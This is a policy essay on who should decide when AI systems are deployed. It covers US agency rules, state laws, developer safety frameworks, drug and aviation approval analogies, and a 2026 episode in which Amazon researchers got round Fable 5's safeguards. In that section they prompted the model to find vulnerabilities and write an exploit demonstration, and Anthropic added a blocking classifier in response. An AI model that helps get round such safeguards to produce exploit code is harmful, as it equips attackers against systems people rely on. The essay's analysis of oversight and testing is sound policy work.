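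Before deployment, the agency must run tests that reflect how the system will perform in real use. If the vendor won't share the model or its data, the agency can query the model and study its answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of the data, the possible effects on people and the costs. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the system has to review it, and the assessment must record who accepts the risk. Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal.

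The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency reports each waiver to OMB and publishes a summary, which gives outsiders some chance to object, but OMB does not have to approve the waiver first. The officer is also responsible for promoting the use of AI across the agency, so the memorandum gives the power to waive requirements to someone whose job is partly to get systems approved.

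Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses, which show how much depends on classification. In the 2024 inventories, made under an earlier memorandum with slightly different categories, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and identified 227 as affecting rights or safety. The totals are not enough to tell whether agencies classified some of the other uses too leniently. Someone would have to examine a sample of those uses to find out.

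### State laws that bind developers to their own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers decide whether to release a model but makes their own safety rules legally enforceable. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including how they review that work when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

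SB 53 does not require a developer's framework to contain any particular threshold or to give the deployment decision to anyone outside the company. The law prevents the developer from quietly ignoring its published framework, but the developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A company's most ambitious promises may also be in a different document from the one that binds it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it described the separate Preparedness Framework as going beyond current legal requirements. In the new framework, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further protections reduce it. For details of who governs deployment, the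 framework refers readers back to the appendix that gives the chief executive the final decision. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is harder to enforce under SB 53.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets developers design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies some power to verify their claims. A year after the law passed, the study finds important choices still open, including which companies the approach should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more complete information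 about serious incidents. The arrangements for verifying developers' claims are thus less developed than those for letting developers manage their own risks. The study's writers and advisers know the field closely, and some have since moved to organizations it discusses, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, follows much the same model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The legislature first passed a version that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition. Even the original bill would have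 let the developer make the first judgement about that risk, since it did not require a regulator's approval before release.

### The case for letting the organization decide

The first argument for self-authorization is that insiders have better information. A developer has the training records, the results of failed tests and the experience of its own staff, and a hospital or a tax office knows its working conditions better than any outsider. OpenAI learned of Astra's possible Critical capabilities from its own tests and acted on the results before the public knew about them. An outside reviewer would have had to obtain the same evidence from the company, and FedRAMP's long exchange with Microsoft shows how slow that can be.

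But commercial pressure can distort a developer's decision even when it fully understands the risk. Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer $200 million and benefit users by another $150 million, but would create a 1% chance of an accident costing $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, more than the combined gain of $350 million, so the release should wait. If the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, however, its own expected cost is $100 million and an early release looks profitable. More accurate tests would not change its decision, because it already knows the odds. Waiting would be the better choice for the developer only if it expected to pay for more than 40% of the damage. These figures are invented, and a company may care about harm it will never pay for.

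Competition adds to the pressure. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this unconditional commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the cautious developer loses influence. It now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

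Anthropic's reasoning may be sound for one company but still lead to a bad result if every company follows it. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

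Another advantage is speed, since a company can stop a training run the same day, whereas a GDPR consultation can take months. But a company can also rewrite its safety rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. Some changes strengthened outside scrutiny, such as the Trust's power to request reviews, so frequent revision does not necessarily mean the rules are getting weaker. Still, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the previous edition, called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and the company could withdraw that commitment with its own board's approval.

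A smaller episode shows how a revision can be both reasonable and convenient for the company making it. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months in the next version of the policy, to avoid rushed and lower-quality tests, according to Anthropic's (2026) page on the policy's history. The explanation is plausible, and a regulator might well have accepted it, but the company did not need a regulator's approval to make the change.

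Self-authorization also makes it clear who owns the risk. If one executive signs, nobody can later claim that another office was in charge, as can happen when an agency, an assessor and FedRAMP all examine the same product. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum with some power over the decider. OpenAI's board can reverse a release, and Anthropic shares unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures. This scrutiny is useful, but the boards belong to the companies, the employees depend on the companies for their jobs, and the yearly check does not cover whether the decisions were right. Outsiders who might be harmed have no part in it.

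The developers partly accept this objection. OpenAI has written that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks", and calls for independent verification and democratically accountable standards. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The two companies disagree on whether an outsider should be able to block a deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator could not do so under OpenAI's proposal of June 2026, whereas the government could under Anthropic's.

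An organization's better information and faster action are good reasons to let it refuse or stop its own system without asking anyone. They are weaker reasons to let it approve a system alone, because the objections all concern decisions to go ahead. Whether it should approve a system alone also depends on who would be harmed. A bank that deploys an assistant to sort its own invoices has good reason to decide carefully because it will bear most of the harm from a mistake, while a developer releasing a model that could help strangers attack a power grid will bear much less.

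### Limits agreed among developers

If competition weakens each company's gate, the companies could agree on a common one. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such an agreement on 30 November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would together set a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This would weaken the argument that a careful company only gives the lead to a careless one, at least among the companies that join.

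The proposal needs a measure that all of them can apply. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* words (or parts of words) that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going below each limit.

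Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Relying on it would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can make it much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI's o1-mini posed a similar problem for California's compute threshold.

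Even with a better measure, someone would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. If each company judged its own, the agreement would set a common standard but leave the decision with the developer, as it is now. If the companies judged one another, each would have a commercial interest in delaying its competitors and would need access to their secrets.

An agreement among competitors to slow their products also invites antitrust claims. On 18 September 2026, before OpenAI made its proposal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow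 safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

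## When a regulator must approve before deployment

Under an approval law, nobody may deploy a product until a regulator approves it. The applicant has the burden of proving that the product meets the standard. *Certified Safe* (2024), in its proposal on frontier models, uses a definition that also requires approval to be based on experiments on the product itself.

The history of US drug law shows why it matters what happens when a regulator doesn't act in time. In 1937 a new liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. Its manufacturer had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days, the company could start selling it. Congress changed this in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, and companies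 have needed the FDA's approval since then.

Even under an approval law, the developer usually initiates the gate by applying. It knows that the product exists, holds most of the evidence and wants to sell. The regulator can wait for an application, because a developer that never applies can't lawfully deploy. But the developer can still classify its product as outside the law, or time its application to suit itself, as firms do in Carpenter and Ting's model.

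### AI medical devices in the United States

US law generally treats software intended to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. Many low-risk devices are exempt from FDA review, but the rest reach the market by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device with no such equivalent, and the target is 150 days. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials of the device itself, and the target is 180 days if no outside panel is involved. These targets exclude the time a company takes to answer the agency's questions, so the wait is often longer.

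In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. The evidence came from 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The software correctly identified 87% of those who had more than mild disease and 90% of those who did not. These numbers are useful because the product has one purpose, and doctors already had a reliable way to tell who had the disease.

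By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, the great majority cleared through the 510(k) route. That route keeps reviews short, but each device only has to resemble an earlier one, so small differences can add up over a long chain of comparisons.

Later changes are a problem for any approval of software. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some of them in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and the risks and benefits. For example, the maker of a retinal scanner might plan to retrain its software on images from a new camera, and commit to releasing the update only if accuracy stays above a stated level on images not used to develop the software. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission,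 but significant changes outside the plan need another review. The regulator thus sets the change trigger, the point at which a change requires another review, before the company has a particular update it is eager to release.

### Self-driving vehicles in Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorization gate for self-driving vehicles. A company applies, and the transport secretary may authorize the vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A statement of safety principles sets the detailed standard, and it must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act requires a named company, the authorized self-driving entity, to take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Withholding safety information from the government or giving it false information can be a crime. The transport secretary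 can later suspend or withdraw the authorization.

In 2025 the government set a target of having the full scheme in operation in the second half of 2027, so the scheme has no record of approval times or refusals yet. It is also unclear how a company will prove that its software matches a careful and competent driver. Serious crashes are rare, and *R-BED* calculates that establishing a low failure rate takes a very large number of uneventful trips.

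The United States has no federal approval gate for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which have traditionally covered equipment such as brakes and lights rather than how well a computer drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test vehicles already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. States can require their own permits, as California does. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by the company Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California had given Cruise a permit to deploy, so its gate had not prevented the accident, but the state was able to suspend the permit 22 days later. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles.

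### China's filing system for public AI services

China has something close to an approval law for chatbots. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't require either step for purely internal deployment.

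The Measures call the procedure a filing, but providers of such services need to complete it before they launch. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after receiving approval. The provider applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the national office makes the final decision. The Measures set no deadline for the security assessment. By the end of March 2025 the administration had listed 346 services. Applications that use a model already on the list can go through a simpler local registration.

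Technical requirements issued in February 2024 specify the evidence that providers must produce. Providers must write at least 2,000 test questions and sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse. The system shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services before release. But the risks on its list include political content that the state forbids, as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a high pass rate is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

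### Certifying a frontier model like an aircraft

*Certified Safe* adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The certification process would start when a developer plans to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The regulator could also include models slightly below this threshold, or ones with unusual designs, which would make the threshold harder to game. The developer would then need permission at several points.

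| Stage | What the developer supplies | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early design | An estimate of training compute | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | The design, data, timetable, predicted capabilities and security measures | Whether training may begin |
| During training | Test results from intermediate versions, and a plan of experiments for the finished model | Whether to pause training, and what the finished model must achieve |
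| Before deployment | The results of the experiments, arguments based on them, and full access to the model | Whether the model may be deployed, and where |
| After deployment | Further tests and reports of incidents | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate |

The most unusual part is that the developer forecasts, before training, how well intermediate versions of the model will score on various tests, with a margin of error. If a version's score falls outside the margin, the developer has to revise its forecast and may have to tighten security. For instance, if the model already matched the best existing models a third of the way through training, the regulator could order a pause. The developer therefore risks an interruption if its forecast is too low and pays for unnecessary protection if it is too high. The stage would also give someone outside the company a reason to examine security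 before the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

While the model trains, the developer and the regulator agree on a "certification basis", a list of requirements that, if all met, would justify deployment. In aviation these requirements are very precise. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. New aircraft designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. The developer then runs the agreed experiments, and the regulator repeats a sample of them, preferably without saying in advance which ones. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower deployment. The final certificate lists the permitted uses, and every other deployment is illegal, including unapproved use inside the company.

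*Certified Safe* cites the safety of US airlines, which had two deaths between 2010 and the paper's publication. That count excludes the 346 people killed in 2018 and 2019 when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Aviation regulators also had decades of accidents to learn from when they wrote their requirements. *Certified Safe* concedes that regulators don't yet have a complete list of requirements for frontier models, or reliable experiments to test every one, and suggests starting with broader principles.

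### The premises of the case for approval

The argument for a regulator's gate has four premises: frontier models could do severe harm that is hard to reverse, some of that harm would fall on people other than the developers, tests before release are informative, and the regulator can judge the results in time. Sexton (2026) argues for such a gate in *Check Before Launch*, written for the think tank Third Way. He wants developers to submit their most powerful models for review before public release, and he wants a ban on releasing any model that fails. He compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear energy. The comparison with cars is weak because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

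Sexton's main concern is that advanced models could help people develop biological weapons or carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. He acknowledges that the catastrophic effects are still theoretical, but says the capabilities are already real, especially in hacking. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, add that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and that models can spread quickly. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can switch it off, though that doesn't undo harm already done. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it can't recall the copies. The irreversibility argument is therefore strongest for models whose weights are published or could be stolen.

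The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, rejects the comparison with medicine. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* describes AI models as information products, closer to software, publishing or speech than to drugs. US law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards and doesn't require permission beforehand. This is a serious objection to a gate like China's, which examines what a chatbot may say. It is weaker against a gate for models that can break into computers by themselves, because the danger there comes from what the model does. Castro also argues that attackers already exploit insecure code and outdated systems, and that the right response is to fix those. Fixing them would reduce the harm from a dangerous model, but slowly, and a government could do this and still require approval.

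The premise that developers do not pay for all the damage their models cause is easier to defend, since this is also the main weakness of letting developers approve their own models. Anderljung and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, conclude that self-regulation is unlikely to give enough protection. Liability could make developers pay for more of the damage, but no company can fully compensate for a catastrophe if the damage exceeds its assets.

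A regulator doesn't bear all the consequences of its decisions either. Victims and the press will blame it for approving a dangerous product, but the people who would have benefited from a useful one may never find out that it was delayed. Replacing the developer's judgement with the regulator's therefore reduces one distortion but may add another, excessive caution.

### How much tests can show before release

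The evidence about IDx-DR was informative because the software had a single task. A frontier model has millions of users with different purposes, some of whom will try to defeat its safeguards. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, supports licences but describes the science of AI evaluation as "very much in its infancy", and notes that even leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after release. A model that behaves well in tests might also behave badly in use.

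Imperfect tests can still be worth requiring. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 10 are dangerous, and a regulator's tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly stop 10% of the safe ones. The regulator approves 83 models, including 2 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share of released models falls from 10% to about 2.4%. Weak tests, however, can hold back many safe models without giving much protection. If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models and stop 30% of the safe ones, the regulator holds back 27 safe models and approves 68 models, of which 5, or about 7.4%, are dangerous.

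A regulator can test for some risks more easily than others. Experts can test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software, as OpenAI did with Astra. It is much harder to establish in a few weeks whether a model will behave safely over a year of unsupervised work. Because current tests are weak, Smith proposes repeating them during training, before deployment and during use, and making monitoring a condition of the licence. Under such a licence, the regulator could revise its first decision.

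### Capacity and speed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, is the American body best placed to run such a gate. Its testing is voluntary, and developers can withdraw at any time. Sexton says its $15 million budget is too small for reliable and systematic assessments. He wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year, the figure also proposed by the America First Policy Institute and in an early draft of a federal AI bill. Castro also wants more money for CAISI, but he wants it to work with developers and have no power to block them.

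The FDA, by comparison, was to spend $680 million on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The comparison is rough because the FDA handles far more products than a frontier AI regulator would. But a frontier regulator would need expensive computing power and would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Smith notes that machine learning expertise is concentrated in industry and academia, and thinks speed may be a licensing body's most important quality.

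The aircraft model fits worst on speed. According to Castro, the safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by planning the final tests during training and letting the developer submit results as they come in. But it assumed in 2024 that developers release a new generation every one or two years, and Sexton now counts the interval in months. If a review takes four months and a developer releases a better model every three, at least one newer model will be waiting whenever the regulator finishes.

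More staff can speed up reviews. Carpenter et al. (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional employees. The size of the staff budget seemed to matter much more than its source. But an AI regulator would need some of its new staff to invent the tests, whereas drug reviewers rely on methods that existed before they were hired.

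### Deadlines and drug safety

Congress could also set deadlines to make a regulator decide quickly. The FDA has had deadlines for drug reviews since 1992, as part of a deal in which companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews. It agreed to decide on 90% of ordinary applications within ten months and on priority drugs within six. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

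In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems. Of the drugs approved just before the deadline, 14% later received the FDA's most severe warning label or left the market, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA objected that it couldn't reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that a deputy director of the agency's drug centre also said it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, approval close to a deadline is normal, not a sign of unusual haste. In July the researchers published a correction. Carpenter admitted that they had missed four or five severe warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News reported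 that in the revised data, which cover 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of the other 226.

The ratio had fallen from nearly five to one to three to one. The percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a handful of errors could change the result that much. The study was also observational, so the drugs that took reviewers until the deadline may simply have been the more difficult ones.

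*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined a longer period and again found that decisions clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. The paper's explanation is that everyone can see at once when an agency misses a deadline, and Congress can punish it by cutting its funds, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the final discussions of warnings and risk management suffer most.

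In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 article, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant" once they had corrected errors in the data and accounted for other differences between the drugs. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so neither side was neutral. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that about a fifth of drug approvals come in a rush in December, and that these drugs are associated with more adverse outcomes. This supports the idea that hurried reviews are worse, though the study looked at the time of year rather than the deadlines set with Congress.

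The evidence is a reason to be careful with deadlines for AI reviews, but it is too contested to predict how much harm they would do. The 2008 researchers recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times. If Congress wants a deadline, it also has to say what happens when time runs out. Automatic approval, as in the 1938 drug law, rewards a developer for submitting more material than the regulator can read. Automatic refusal lets an underfunded regulator block a model without giving a reason. A short extension, with a published explanation and access for a few trusted users in the meantime, would limit both problems. Sexton similarly recommends early access for the people who defend critical infrastructure and time limits on decisions to block a model.

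### Foreign models and political pressure

Two further objections would stand even if all four premises were true. Castro argues that a US gate would burden American companies while developers abroad kept publishing models that anyone can download. A regulator can require approval before a foreign company sells its service in the country, as China does, but it can't do much about a file that is already on the internet. The benefit of a gate therefore depends on how far the models it covers are ahead of those it doesn't. If similar models become freely available six months later, the gate gives defenders about six months to repair their systems. That may help a lot in cybersecurity, where a repair can remove a flaw for good, but less with biological weapons, where defences take years to build.

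The other objection is that politicians will misuse the power to approve. Castro points to the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War and asks how it would have gone if the government could have held up all the company's models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an approval agency to favour some companies, punish others and fall under the influence of the industry it regulates. It considers retaliation a particular risk because people use AI to express opinions. Sexton accepts that giving the power to the executive branch would invite interference from the White House.

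He replies that the White House already has a veto in practice, because it used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market. The Cato Institute partly agrees. It considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and undesirable for AI, but judges the informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". If Congress created the process, officials would have to publish their reasons, companies and scientists could challenge them, and the statute would limit what the agency could do. Cato wants Congress to write such limits into law, for significant risks only, and to leave as much development as possible to industry.

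## When a government intervenes without an approval law: the United States in 2026

The veto that Sexton describes comes from powers such as export control, not from a law on AI. The government can use these powers to stop a release or end one that has already happened, but no federal statute gives an agency general power to approve or refuse the release of AI models. A developer therefore doesn't need permission to deploy a model, but can't be sure the government will let the deployment continue. In June 2026 the administration set up a voluntary testing scheme and, ten days later, used its export powers to take two models off the market.

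### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Much of it is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.

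The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organizations that will receive the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Much of the press, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, described this as access before public release. The difference matters when a developer releases a model in stages. Suppose it plans to give a model to selected security firms on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. Under the order's wording, the government could have access from 30 January. If the 30 days were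 counted back from public release, access would begin on 1 April, a month after the security firms received the model. Counted that way, the period would never begin for a model with no planned public release.

The order does not require a developer to take part, or to wait for a favourable result if it does. It also bars agencies from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer that thinks officials have misclassified its model can't sue on the basis of the order.

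Voluntary testing predated the order. On 5 May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. The order added the NSA's classified threshold and a role for the government in choosing who gets early access.

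### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organizations in Anthropic's defensive security programme, Project Glasswing, could use it.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, UK AISI, private firms and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. In a Reuters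 article carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the deployment. Even if it had, no law made that approval binding on the officials who gave it.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

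Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone,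 including American customers.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick explained in his letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Dawn reported. In public, officials mostly talked about the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found it. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration acted reluctantly.

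The two reasons are compatible, because a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak. Citing the news site Semafor, Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used this one. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

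Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions network defenders would normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

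The public evidence supports Anthropic's technical argument more than the government's. But Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and chose to show Moussouris the report, and the government has not published an assessment that outsiders could compare with those tests. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the problem was partly Anthropic's attitude, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic later built a fix, though it still considered the flaw minor.

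Anthropic's broader objection was that a standard under which one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases, because the company doubts that any developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It still accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided the government does so under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

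### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex to a new letter. The letter cited "diversion risks", the danger that a model ends up with the wrong users, and stated that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026), so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order is understandable because the government knew who would be using it.

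On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, tell officials about malicious activity, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks certain requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government's own testers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. By the company's account, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, including the one whose weakness had prompted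 the order. Strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but officials have not explained why they considered this one dangerous.

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would also give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for testing. The administration had been seeking this kind of cooperation through its voluntary framework.

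### Who held the six powers

The voluntary framework and the export directive divide the powers of a gate very differently.

| Power | Voluntary framework under the order | Export directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer, by asking whether its model is covered | The Commerce Department, after warnings from Amazon and others |
| Set the standard | The NSA director | Nobody published one |
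| Produce evidence | The government, using access from the developer | Amazon's researchers and, by Commerce's account, the government |
| Judge the evidence | The NSA director | Commerce and White House officials |
| Decide | The developer | The commerce secretary |
| Enforce or reopen | The order names nobody | The Commerce Department, through penalties or by withdrawing the controls |

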